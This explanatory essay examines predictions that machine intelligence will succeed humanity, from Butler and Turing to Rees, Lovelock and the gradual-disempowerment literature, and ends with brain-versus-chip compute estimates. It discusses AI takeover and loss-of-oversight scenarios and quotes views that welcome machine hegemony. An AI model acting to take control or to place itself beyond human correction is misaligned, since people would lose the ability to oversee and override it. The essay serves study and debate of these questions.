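# Will machines succeed humanity, and how soon?

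## The claim and where it came from

Machine succession is a lasting state in which machine intelligences, rather than biological humans, make the decisions that shape civilisation. People have predicted something like this since the 1860s. Some thought humans would die out, others that humans would live on comfortably as a sort of pet, and a few that humans would gradually turn into the machines. They agree that civilisation run by biological beings is a short first stage in a much longer history.

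The British astronomer Martin Rees made a compact case for the claim while writing about aliens. In September 2015 astronomers noticed that a distant star was flickering highly irregularly, and people wondered whether enormous artificial structures were the cause. Rees responded in the Nautilus essay *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015), arguing that if anyone finds evidence of an alien civilisation, it will very probably come from machines rather than living creatures. He and the astrophysicist Mario Livio restated the argument in the Scientific American article *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, as a reply to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why an old galaxy shows no sign of other civilisations.

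Take away the aliens and an argument about humanity remains:

1. Organic brains have limits. Chemistry and metabolism cap the size and processing power of a "wet" brain, and human brains may already be close to the cap.
2. Electronic computers do not share those limits, and quantum computers perhaps still less.
3. Machines will therefore surpass more and more human abilities, and only the date is in dispute. In Rees's words, people disagree about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel".
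4. On the cosmic clock the date hardly matters. Decades and centuries are both an instant beside the time that evolution took to produce humans, and less than a millionth of the time still to come.
5. So organic intelligence of the human kind is a brief phase. It may be only one or two more centuries before inorganic intelligence overtakes or transcends humans, and that intelligence could then go on developing for billions of years.

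Rees expects machines to eventually exceed us intellectually by as much as we exceed a bug or, in his version with Livio, a comb jelly. He is confident about this direction but much less sure about the particulars. In *How soon will robots take over the world?* (2015), a newspaper piece from the same year, he called scientists "rotten forecasters" and doubted that anyone can predict the path of technology as far ahead as 2050.

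### Terms, and three questions in one

The argument rests on a contrast between the evolution of machines and Darwin's natural selection. Living things vary and pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and those whose traits help them survive and breed leave more descendants. Populations change slowly this way, over many generations, without anyone planning it. Human brains have altered little since our ancestors lived on the African savannah, whereas engineers can redesign a computer every few years. Rees and Livio think machines will keep evolving at this faster pace, without natural selection, so they need not inherit human aggression.

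"Machines will surpass us" can refer to the arrival of either human-level AI or superintelligence. Human-level AI can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people can. Surveys define it in several ways, which matters a good deal when comparing the dates that experts give. Superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in almost every field. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote that humans may build human-level AI this century and that it may then lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than the whole of biological humanity. A person could expect human-level AI but doubt that superintelligence would follow.

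A bigger gap comes later in the argument. Rees draws conclusions about whether machines can surpass human thinking, whether they will then dominate, and when. The limits of brains, and computers' freedom from them, bear only on the first question. A species might build minds better than its own and keep them working for it, so a conclusion about who runs civilisation needs a further reason. Rees and Livio do not set out that reason as a separate step. They write that few people doubt machines will surpass or enhance our capabilities and that the only question is when. In the next sentence they move from ability to dominance, reporting that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and some other futurists expect "AI dominance" within a few decades.

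Rees comes closest to filling the gap when he writes about space. Vacuum is hard on living bodies, and a journey beyond the nearest stars takes longer than a human life. Machines need neither air nor a planet, so they could come to dominate most of the places where anything happens by going where humans cannot, without taking anything from the people on Earth. This differs from machines taking over a human government, and it would presumably happen on a different timetable.

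The question of how soon also has to be asked separately for human-level AI, superintelligence and machine succession, because a date for one does not give a date for the next.

### From Butler to Lovelock

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter signed "Cellarius". Its writer was Samuel Butler, later a novelist, and it is collected in his *Canterbury Pieces*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life. He traced them all back to the lever and cited the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, to show how far they had developed. He argued that usefulness to man had shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals. People in his day debated what sort of creature would succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth", and Butler answered that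 "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

Butler gave the terms of the takeover more thought than his joking tone suggests. He wrote that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. The machines would treat humans kindly because they would need them for food, repairs and, above all, reproduction. Until machines had reproductive organs of their own, they would be "entirely dependent upon man" for the survival of their kind. Butler still thought the outcome was "simply a question of time", which is very nearly Rees's third step. He ended by demanding the destruction of every machine on Earth, and added that if anyone objected that this was impossible, it would show that human servitude had already begun.

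Two years later he published the opposite view in the same newspaper. He now argued that machines are extra limbs, and that an umbrella or a railway train belongs to the human body much as a hand does. It was a mistake, he wrote, to treat machines as separate creatures and "to anticipate their final triumph over mankind". He attributed this mistake to "a previous correspondent", though the earlier letter was his own. When he worked the machines into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), some reviewers took those chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense, which Butler denied. It is hard to tell how far he believed any of it. But his two letters contain a dispute that continues today, over whether machines are rivals of humanity or parts of it.

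The British physicist J. D. Bernal based his whole forecast on the second possibility. In his 1929 book *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, he described successors who begin as humans and rebuild themselves. He wrote that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end" and complained that a civilised worker's limbs are "mere parasites" that use nine-tenths of the energy in his food. He imagined surgeons saving a dying man by keeping only his brain, in a short cylinder with an artificial blood supply, and connecting its nerves to instruments and motors. He reasoned that if a nerve can connect to a machine, it can connect through the machine to another brain. Linked brains would form a compound mind that outlived its members, because new brains could replace the old ones as they died. Finally, synthetic parts would replace the brain cells themselves, until the organic inheritance had effectively gone.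 Bernal thought this might happen as gradually and imperceptibly as life first appeared.

Bernal also anticipated Rees's point that the cold emptiness between planets suits a mechanised being better than an organic one. He wrote that those living there would increasingly feel "the advantage of containing no organic material at all". He thought his scheme, or something like it, had "about an even chance of occurring". Perhaps a tenth of humanity, the scientists and those who thought like them, would transform themselves and leave. The rest might keep the Earth as a "human zoo", so well run that they never noticed they were in one. He saw obstacles, chiefly that scientists are emotionally conservative and would be shocked at the suggestion that they were founding a new species, but he expected these obstacles to weaken with time.

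Unlike these two men, Alan Turing had digital computers to consider. He predicted in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes this prediction as its first entry on a rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover.

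The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism by which machines could quickly surpass people, first in 1959 and more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines," Good wrote in the 1965 article. Machines in Butler's letter improve because people keep tinkering with them, whereas Good expected machines to take over that work, so that the pace would no longer depend on human engineers.

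Good thought machines could surpass humans in intelligence, but he left open whether they would rule. He opened his article by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also called it the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge kept this condition when he quoted the passage decades later.

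In 1966 Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway wrote in a book on extraterrestrial intelligence that any society which develops highly intelligent automata "must resign itself to being completely dominated and controlled" by them. The only way they saw to avoid this was to keep the automata far less intelligent than their makers and to destroy them or wipe their memories at regular intervals. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003) brought the passage back to attention in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. He explains that a more exciting book by Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan, published the same year, had overshadowed MacGowan and Ordway's.

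Butler had argued that machines remained dependent on humans because they needed human help to reproduce. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that they would stop needing it. His argument starts from the fact that humans inherit through both genes and culture, and that culture (books, tools, software) changes far faster. Culture still needs humans to carry it. But "sooner or later", Moravec wrote, machines will know enough to handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". Culture can then pass directly from machine to machine, without human biology. Moravec called this a "new genetic takeover", alluding to the hypothesis that DNA or RNA once displaced a cruder copying system, such as clay. In the new takeover, DNA would itself be displaced.

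Moravec was cheerful about this. He called intelligent robots humanity's "artificial progeny" and said parents can take pride in children who surpass them. In the book, as he recalled in Moravec (1998), he predicted that a ten-thousand-dollar personal computer would reach humanlike performance in about forty years.

Dick applied the forecast to the whole universe. He started from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate how many technological civilisations the galaxy holds. The last factor, L, is the number of years such a civilisation lasts. Dick complained that astronomers had argued at length about the size of L but had hardly asked what a civilisation becomes in that time. He estimated that the first intelligence in the universe could have arisen seven and a half billion years ago. He argued that in any civilisation that survives for long, cultural evolution overtakes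 biological evolution, because a society that can improve intelligence will do so (he called this the Intelligence Principle).

Dick then gave the stages rough durations. A technological civilisation less than a hundred years old is still biological. Between a hundred and a thousand years it may consist of hybrids of human and machine, and beyond a thousand it has almost certainly become postbiological, meaning that its intelligence no longer runs on evolved living tissue. If the biological stage lasts about a thousand years and the later one about a billion, the ratio of those assumed lengths implies that only one civilisation in a million is biological at any given time. Rees's last two steps rest on the same comparison of a short stage with a very long one. Neither man claimed to have thought of it first. Rees credits the physicist Paul Davies with a similar view, and Dick lists Davies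 among several predecessors.

James Lovelock published the most recent of these classic statements in 2019, around his hundredth birthday. He was known for the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that the Earth and its organisms behave as a single system that keeps the planet fit for life. In *Novacene* he predicted a new geological epoch in which electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, become the dominant form of life. They would improve themselves by deliberate choice and think so much faster than people that we might seem to them as slow and passive as plants do to us. Lovelock nonetheless expected them to keep organic life going, humans included, perhaps as pets, because living things help to cool the planet. The sun is gradually growing hotter, and electronic beings would suffer from an overheated Earth too. Unlike Butler's machines, which spare humanity because they need its hands, Lovelock's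 would have no use for our labour and would look after us as part of this cooling system.

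## What would count as a machine successor

Rees ends his Nautilus essay by calling humanity the forerunner of a culture "dominated by machines", but he does not explain how anyone would recognise such a culture. The older predictions do not settle it either, because Butler's domesticated humans, the contented inmates of Bernal's zoo and Lovelock's pets would live under different arrangements. Rees's machines might be nowhere near people. "Dominated" could refer to the share of thinking that machines do, how many of the minds are machines, the resources they control, or who has the final say in decisions.

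### Four measures of dominance

Rees is mostly thinking of the share of thinking that machines do. He expects AI to "utterly swamp" what human-type brains do, "by any definition of 'thinking'". But the count depends heavily on the definition, as *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) illustrates. It was published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, which estimated that OpenAI's model GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for an eight-hour day gets through roughly 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million digital workers. But a token from GPT-5 may not be equivalent to a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore looked at software tasks as well, and found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on work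 that takes a person an hour, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods produced a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of what a human brain needs gives about 100,000. All of these figures are for the same company with the same chips, and Epoch AI warns that none of them means GPT-5 could do that many people's jobs.

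Minds are even harder to count, because it is not obvious whether an AI model holding a million conversations at once is one mind or a million. Rees suggests that an alien civilisation might be a single integrated intelligence. If something like that ran the Earth, it would make all the decisions even though people outnumbered it eight billion to one.

Control of resources means the power to direct energy, land, factories and money. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy and that about 60% of the country's output goes to labour. People therefore steer the economy both as buyers and as workers. Both figures could fall a long way while people stayed rich, for instance if they lived on dividends or a state income while machines did most of the earning and investing. Legal ownership is a poor guide to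 control, because humans might hold every share in an economy that they no longer understood or directed.

Machine succession depends on who has the final say. Machines would have succeeded humanity if their goals prevailed over people's when the two conflicted on important matters, and if people who regretted giving that power away could not take it back.

Machines can do nearly all the thinking without having the final say. Computers already do almost all of the world's arithmetic, but people still run the banks. Similarly, a trillion AI workers could design a society's medicines and draft its laws while human governments chose the aims, rejected what they disliked and switched off whatever they wanted. Humans would do only a tiny share of the thinking, but machines would not have succeeded them. Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, describes a "hyper computer"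 that might give its controller dominance of international finance and strategy. The computer does the thinking in that example, but its controller has the power. Conversely, a fairly modest machine that commanded every army would have the final say while doing very little of the world's thinking.

The test of whether people still have the final say has to be what they could get done if the machines opposed it, not just what the law allows. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI labour may become too fast, too large and too complex for people to oversee, in which case people could keep a legal veto but lose the knowledge needed to use it. They also distinguish explicit control, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, from implicit control. States and companies have had to keep people fed and reasonably cooperative because nothing works without them, and a population could lose this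 implicit influence while keeping all its votes.

### Outcomes that resemble succession

Human extinction and machine succession can each happen without the other. A pandemic could kill everyone and leave no machine in charge, and machines could take charge while eight billion people got on with their lives. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, defines terms for different kinds of extinction in Salon (2023). In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out permanently. In final extinction, it dies out and leaves no successors. In normative extinction, there are successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that they ought to have. Machine succession can accompany terminal extinction, but it excludes final extinction for as long as the machines last. A forecaster can therefore treat succession and final extinction as mutually exclusive, but would be wrong to treat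 succession and terminal extinction that way, because some futures contain both.

People could also lose control without dying out. Kulveit and colleagues call humans disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They are mainly concerned with gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control by handing over work and decisions in many small steps, without any machine seizing power. In relative disempowerment, the milder version, people keep their wealth and perhaps grow richer, but most economic activity comes to serve machine operations that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Either version would amount to machine succession if it lasted, though people might not be able to detect the milder one from their standard of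 living.

Most people could lose their power without machines gaining it. A small group might own the AI systems and use them to rule everyone else, in which case a few humans would still make the decisions. A gradual decline could also end with nobody in charge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, discusses one in which AI erodes economic and political systems, making a general collapse more likely. Such a collapse might leave neither people nor machines able to run a civilisation.

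Merger is the related outcome that is hardest to distinguish from succession. As the optimistic alternative to a computer that develops its own goals, Rees mentions that humans might merge with computers, perhaps "subsuming their individuality into a common consciousness". The result would be posthuman, meaning descended from humans, biologically or culturally, but too different to be called human. Posthumans need not be machines. Rees allows that interstellar travellers could be silicon-based, or could be organic creatures who had "won the battle with death" or learned to hibernate.

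One test for a hybrid of brain and computer is which part makes the decisions. If a living brain still chooses and the electronics supply it with memory and speed, a biological being remains in charge. If the electronics would go on making much the same choices after the brain tissue had died, the hybrid is a machine for the purposes of this question. Many possible hybrids fall between these two cases, and Bernal's scheme of replacing the brain bit by bit would pass through all of them. If humanity took that route, machines might succeed it without the change happening in any particular year.

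A human-run society with very many AI workers is the easiest case to mistake for succession from the outside, and its beginnings are already visible. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest users of Codex, its coding agent, regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day by running several agents in parallel. Inside OpenAI itself, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, people decide what needs doing and agents take on bounded pieces of it. High-level planning was a small part of what the agents did, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed a human to step in at least once. However many agents were added, this would become machine succession only if people lost the ability to set the tasks and refuse the results.

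### Trying the definition on hard cases

Brain emulation means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that it thinks as the original did. If this proved possible, emulations of former people might come to hold every office and own every company, while biological humans died out or lived on pensions. This would be machine succession even though the emulations remembered their human lives, because the minds making the decisions would run on computers.

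Philosophers disagree about whether humanity would survive if machines replaced us. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, explains that Nick Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and that Toby Ord wants the word to cover any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Both would say that humanity continues. Finneron-Burns thinks that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so it ends if emulations or other AIs replace us, even if they can do everything we can. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to argue that bodies should matter because we care that our own kind produces science and music, even though it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos which species does. This appeal to kinship looks weaker against emulations than against other machines, because a woman might reasonably feel closer to an emulation of her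 sister than to a stranger with a body.

In a second case, people stay on Earth while machines spread through space. Rees describes something close to this. He expects advanced AI to prefer space for its large construction projects, and he notes that the organic makers of an alien machine "might still exist on their home planet". Humans could also begin the move into space. In *Curtains For Us All?*, Rees predicts that settlers on Mars, rather than people on Earth, will start the posthuman era by modifying their genes, turning themselves into cyborgs and perhaps downloading themselves into computers.

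In this case, machines would eventually do most of the thinking, control most of the resources and make most of the decisions in the civilisation that originated on Earth, though people on Earth itself might still govern themselves as they do now. Machines would then have succeeded humanity in the civilisation as a whole but not on Earth, so a forecast would have to specify which of the two it was about. This case also somewhat weakens the idea of a "brief phase", because organic intelligence could last as long as the Earth stays habitable. Only the period during which it was the sole or leading kind of intelligence would be brief. It would also matter whether people on Earth could defend their independence or kept it only because the machines had no interest in taking it.

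A benevolent AI government might cure diseases, prevent wars and leave people freer in daily life than any government before it. Even so, it would count as a machine successor if voters could not dismiss it, and as a very capable civil service if they could. The two cases would be hard to tell apart, because people would have no reason to test whether they could remove a government that always did what they wanted.

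It isn't obvious what treating people well means. Conitzer's *Ant aligned humans* imagines humans who serve the interests of ants. It distinguishes humans who look after ants according to human ideas of good care from humans who do what the ants would want, by the ants' own concepts. The second arrangement is closer to how people usually picture AI serving humanity, but it has a drawback. In one of the stories, the devoted humans could have stopped a disease from spreading among the ants if they had spent some time learning about the world. A machine government might likewise have to choose between following our wishes and acting on knowledge we lacked. The machines would make that choice unless people had some way of enforcing their own view.

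In the next case, machines outlive humanity and then break down within a century. They might run on existing power stations and stored spare parts until these gave out. Machines would have the final say during that century, since no humans would be left to overrule them. But they could not renew the equipment they had inherited, and once the last of them stopped, the outcome would be final extinction in Torres's sense. It seems wrong to call this a lasting state, and it cannot support an argument about billions of years.

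An arrangement should count as "lasting" if it has no end already built into it, because any fixed number of years would be an arbitrary threshold. A machine civilisation that could replace all its own parts would still have been a successor if an asteroid destroyed it after two hundred years. Complete independence from human labour (material self-sufficiency) is not strictly necessary, at least while there are people. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, raises the possibility of machines that still need some human workers but can direct them because the AI has all the knowledge. Such machines could rule, provided the workers could not use the machines' dependence on them as leverage.

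### The dispute over descent

Whatever ruled after a machine succession would have human origins, if only because people built the first machines. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson goes further and argues that AIs are literally our descendants, in the sense used in the general theory of Darwinian selection. Selection favours anything that tends to cause similar things with the same tendency to exist later, and those later things are its descendants. This can happen through culture as well as DNA, since a person who gets others to adopt her habits leaves cultural descendants without affecting anyone's genes. Hanson believes that culture has been the main driver of human evolution for many hundreds of thousands of years. AI systems are now inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can, so on this theory they are our descendants.

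He connects this to two habits he finds in all evolved things. They are wary of rivals who exist alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. Future AIs do not exist yet, so he currently counts them as descendants.

Under Hanson's definition, almost anything can be a descendant. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants, though poor ones, since they share few features with you and friction soon stops them. A novel that leads other writers to produce similar novels is a better descendant, as is a computer virus that can alter the copies it makes. Because the definition is so broad, Hanson's argument also needs a way to decide which descendants deserve indulgence. He favours those that inherit more of our features, need our support most, do least harm to our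 other descendants and seem likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AI to score well on these criteria. But our other descendants include our children, and people who fear AI worry that it would harm them. His contrast between descendants and rivals also holds only until an AI is running, because it then exists alongside living people and can be both.

Readers who replied to Hanson raised a different problem. One wrote that people rarely give moral weight to descendants as such, and instead care about particular people they have relationships with, and about humanity in general because of shared traits such as the capacity for human-like experience. Another complained that biologists use "descendant" for biological offspring, which Hanson could accept without weakening his argument much. A third asked why anyone should care about having AI descendants at all, since instinct and tradition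 have taught people to care about biological ones, and using the same word for AIs does not extend that concern to them. This seems right as an objection to arguing from the word "descendant", but it does not show that people could never become attached to AIs. The first reader thought more people might if they came to see AIs as beings with moral claims.

In an extract from *Novacene* in Nautilus, Lovelock called people "parents of the cyborgs" for a more modest reason than Hanson's. He could see no way for electronic life to arise from scratch on any planet, so he concluded that it must always have organic ancestors. His argument covers only the machines' origin and leaves open how much of us they carry on.

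Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks that talk of AI heirs hides a second group of would-be successors, humans who enhance their bodies, upload their minds and merge with machines. These transformed humans would be "extensions of us", whereas AIs built from nothing would displace humanity like an invasive species on an island. Successionism, the view that humanity should welcome replacement by AI, usually refers to replacement by these separate AIs, and many people who reject it still want humans to transform themselves. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that "we" can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines.

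Torres also distinguishes people who want posthumans to live beside ordinary humans from people who want posthumans to replace them. Torres doubts that coexistence would last, because posthumans would have no use for us and would want the resources we were using. Lovelock expected the opposite, that electronic beings would look after organic life. Both are predictions about what posthumans would value, and neither can be checked by observation because no posthumans exist yet.

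Torres's warning about the two groups holds either way. Someone who opposes AI heirs may still be working towards a world without *Homo sapiens*. If the transformed humans ended up as software and made all the decisions, that would also be machine succession, as with the emulations.

### Consciousness

Finally, machines could succeed humanity without being conscious. If they could plan, invent, repair themselves and outmanoeuvre any human who resisted, they would have the final say, because that depends on what they can do. Anyone counting minds, however, would have to decide whether a mind must be conscious. If it must, none of these machines would count.

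Consciousness could affect events indirectly. If high competence required it, highly competent machines would have to be conscious. People might also hand over power more readily to machines that they believed had feelings, but that effect would depend on the belief, whether or not it was true.

Consciousness matters much more to whether succession would be good. In Scientific American, Rees and Livio reject the view that asking whether machines are conscious is as empty as asking whether submarines swim. They argue that if the machines are what philosophers call "zombies", beings that act as if they were conscious but have no inner life, we would not value their experiences as we do our own, and the future would seem "rather bleak". If the machines are conscious, they write, "we should surely welcome the prospect of their future hegemony".

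Rees sounds less troubled by the question in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, where he writes that once robots can interpret their surroundings as adeptly as we do, we will have no more reason to dismiss them as zombies than to dismiss other people that way. The comparison is not quite fair. Part of our reason for thinking that other people have inner lives is that their brains are like ours, and that reason doesn't apply to robots.

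"Surely welcome" also overstates the case, since conscious machines could be miserable or treat people terribly. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues more cautiously that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors have both the intelligence and the sentience that make humans special. Her underlying condition is that large numbers of beings live well throughout the long future. She adds in a footnote that even a takeover by non-sentient AI, with humanity extinct, might meet this condition if the AI then created many beings of some other kind who lived well. Finneron-Burns would not accept any of these futures as a substitute for ours, because she thinks it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct.

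## Whether machines can out-think brains

Rees's argument begins with two claims about physics. Human brains may be close to the most that living tissue can do, and electronic computers aren't bound by tissue's limits. Comparing the two kinds of hardware helps test both claims.

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and has some 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells, which signal one another through at least 100 trillion junctions called synapses. The H100 in the table is an Nvidia chip, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, with more computing power than any other that Epoch AI tracks.

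| | Human brain | Electronic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Basic parts | 86 billion neurons | 80 billion transistors in one H100 |
| How often a part acts | about once a second on average, rarely more than a few hundred times | nearly 2 billion times a second |
| Speed of signals | from under 1 to about 100 metres a second | 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Power | 20 watts | up to 700 watts for one H100, 946 million watts for Colossus 2 |
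| Size | what fits in a skull | Colossus 2 holds the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s |

Slow signals are one reason a brain cannot simply grow larger. A signal on one of the fastest nerve fibres takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine spread over several cities could in principle send signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does.

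Counting neurons and transistors is less informative, because a neuron does much more than a transistor, which is only a switch. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) revisits the simplified neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts devised in the 1940s. It multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total passes a threshold. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these units can implement any logic circuit. Today's artificial neural networks use descendants of the same unit, but a single living neuron seems to perform more complicated computations than this unit does.

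### How close brains are to their limits

Evolution could enlarge the human brain or shrink its parts, but both changes have drawbacks. A larger head makes birth more dangerous. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but already uses about a fifth of its resting energy. Signals also travel further in a larger brain, and the usual way to speed them up is to thicken the fibres, which takes up more room and increases the distances further.

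Noise limits how thin nerve fibres can be. A nerve signal depends on tiny channels in the cell's membrane, which sometimes open at random. One random opening makes no difference in a thick fibre but can set off a false signal in a very thin one. Faisal, White and Laughlin calculated in 2005 that false signals would swamp any fibre thinner than about a tenth of a micrometre, and the thinnest fibres in real brains are about that thick.

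The brain's wiring also looks economical. Solé and Seoane describe Rent's rule, a regularity that engineers first noticed in computer circuits. If a block of N elements in a larger network has C connections to everything outside the block, then C = k × N^p, where k is the average number of links per element and p is a number between 0 and 1. If p is 0.75, a block with 10,000 times as many elements needs only 1,000 times as many outside connections. Most links therefore stay short and local, which saves space. Brains and densely packed chips both follow the rule, although neither was copied from the other.

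All this suggests that evolution has tuned the brain well within the limits of its materials, but it is weaker evidence that human brains are near the maximum for living tissue. A sperm whale's brain weighs around eight kilograms, so larger brains are possible, though nobody thinks size alone made whales cleverer than people. Parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons per gram of brain as primates do. According to Solé and Seoane, the ancestors of birds and mammals split about 340 million years ago and their brains are organised very differently, yet they arrived at similar mental abilities. Bird brains may well have drawbacks at human size, but they show that the primate layout is neither the only good one nor the densest.

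The second step of Rees's argument is also somewhat overstated. In chips, as in brains, wires take up space and computation produces heat. Electronic machines aren't limited by skull size, the birth canal or slow nerve fibres. Their builders can expand them by adding more buildings, but must still pay for wiring, power and cooling.

Rees adds that quantum computers might be even less constrained. They use quantum states to solve certain problems, such as factoring large numbers or simulating molecules, much faster than ordinary computers can. Nobody has shown that they would speed up thinking in general, so the argument is stronger if it is based on ordinary chips.

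### The least energy a thought can cost

Physics does set a floor under the energy cost of computing, and the floor is the same for neurons and transistors. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked it out in 1961. To erase a bit is to reset a memory cell to zero whether it held a zero or a one. Two possible states become one, and afterwards nobody can tell from the cell which it was. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow that disorder simply to vanish, so it has to leave the cell as heat. The least possible heat is

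kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules for each bit.

At a brain's body temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is slightly higher, 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. If the brain spent all of its 20 watts erasing bits at this minimum, it could erase about 7 × 10^21 a second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, uses this reasoning to put an upper limit on the brain's computing power. He does not consider the method conclusive, but it contributes to his view that there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain would take more than 10^21 operations a second.

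Brains and chips both use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, the least needed to erase one bit. Colossus 2 draws about 850 watts for each H100-equivalent of computing capacity, and an H100 can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Each operation therefore uses about 4 × 10^-13 joules, or 150 million times the one-bit minimum. A single operation erases many bits, but even if it erases a thousand, the chip uses 150,000 times the minimum. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts is closer to the minimum, using about 7 million times the one-bit figure for each operation.

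Engineers cannot use all of this room. A switch that ran close to the limit would flip by accident, because the random jostling of atoms carries a similar amount of energy, and moving data along wires also takes energy. However, the limit applies only to erasing information, and in 1973 Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle work in reversible steps that erase almost nothing. The limit is also lower for a colder machine. On Earth, refrigeration uses up the energy saved, but a machine in deep space could shed heat to its surroundings without refrigeration, which gives Rees one more reason to expect machines to prefer it there.

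### All human brains against all AI chips

Rees gives no date for when machines will overtake brains, but it is simple to calculate one version of it, the date when the world's AI chips can perform as many operations a second as all human brains combined.

The brain's computing power is much less certain than that of machines. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who was then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating it. One uses Landauer's limit. Another starts with a part of the nervous system that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. A third, which he did not examine closely, is based on how much information the brain moves around. He trusts the fourth method most, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's own mechanisms well enough to do what the brain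 does.

That method gives a range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. The range is so wide because the method multiplies three uncertain figures: the number of synapses (10^14 to 10^15), the signals each receives per second (0.1 to 1), and the operations needed to model what a synapse does with a signal (1 to 100). Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second is enough, given the right software. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

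Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, and it allows three months for buyers to install them. At 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second each, the chips installed by the end of March 2026 could perform 4.0 × 10^22 operations a second. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, the brains of the world's 8.3 billion people would together perform 8.3 × 10^22, about twice as many as the chips. At the high end, they would perform 8.3 × 10^26, about 21,000 times as many.

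If the stock of chips multiplies by the same factor every year, the time t in years until the two sides are equal is

t = ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth)

The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At the high end, ln(21,000) is about 9.95 and ln(3) is about 1.10, so t is about nine years. We can also try a slower rate, because Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That rate applies to new sales rather than the whole stock, but if sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will eventually do so too.

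| Operations a second per brain | Brains' lead in March 2026 | Crossing if the stock triples yearly | Crossing at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2.1 times | late 2026 | early 2027 |
| 10^15 | 210 times | early 2031 | early 2032 |
| 10^17 | 21,000 times | spring 2035 | early 2037 |

The uncertainty about brains shifts the answer by more than eight years. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but that shifts the answer by less than five months.

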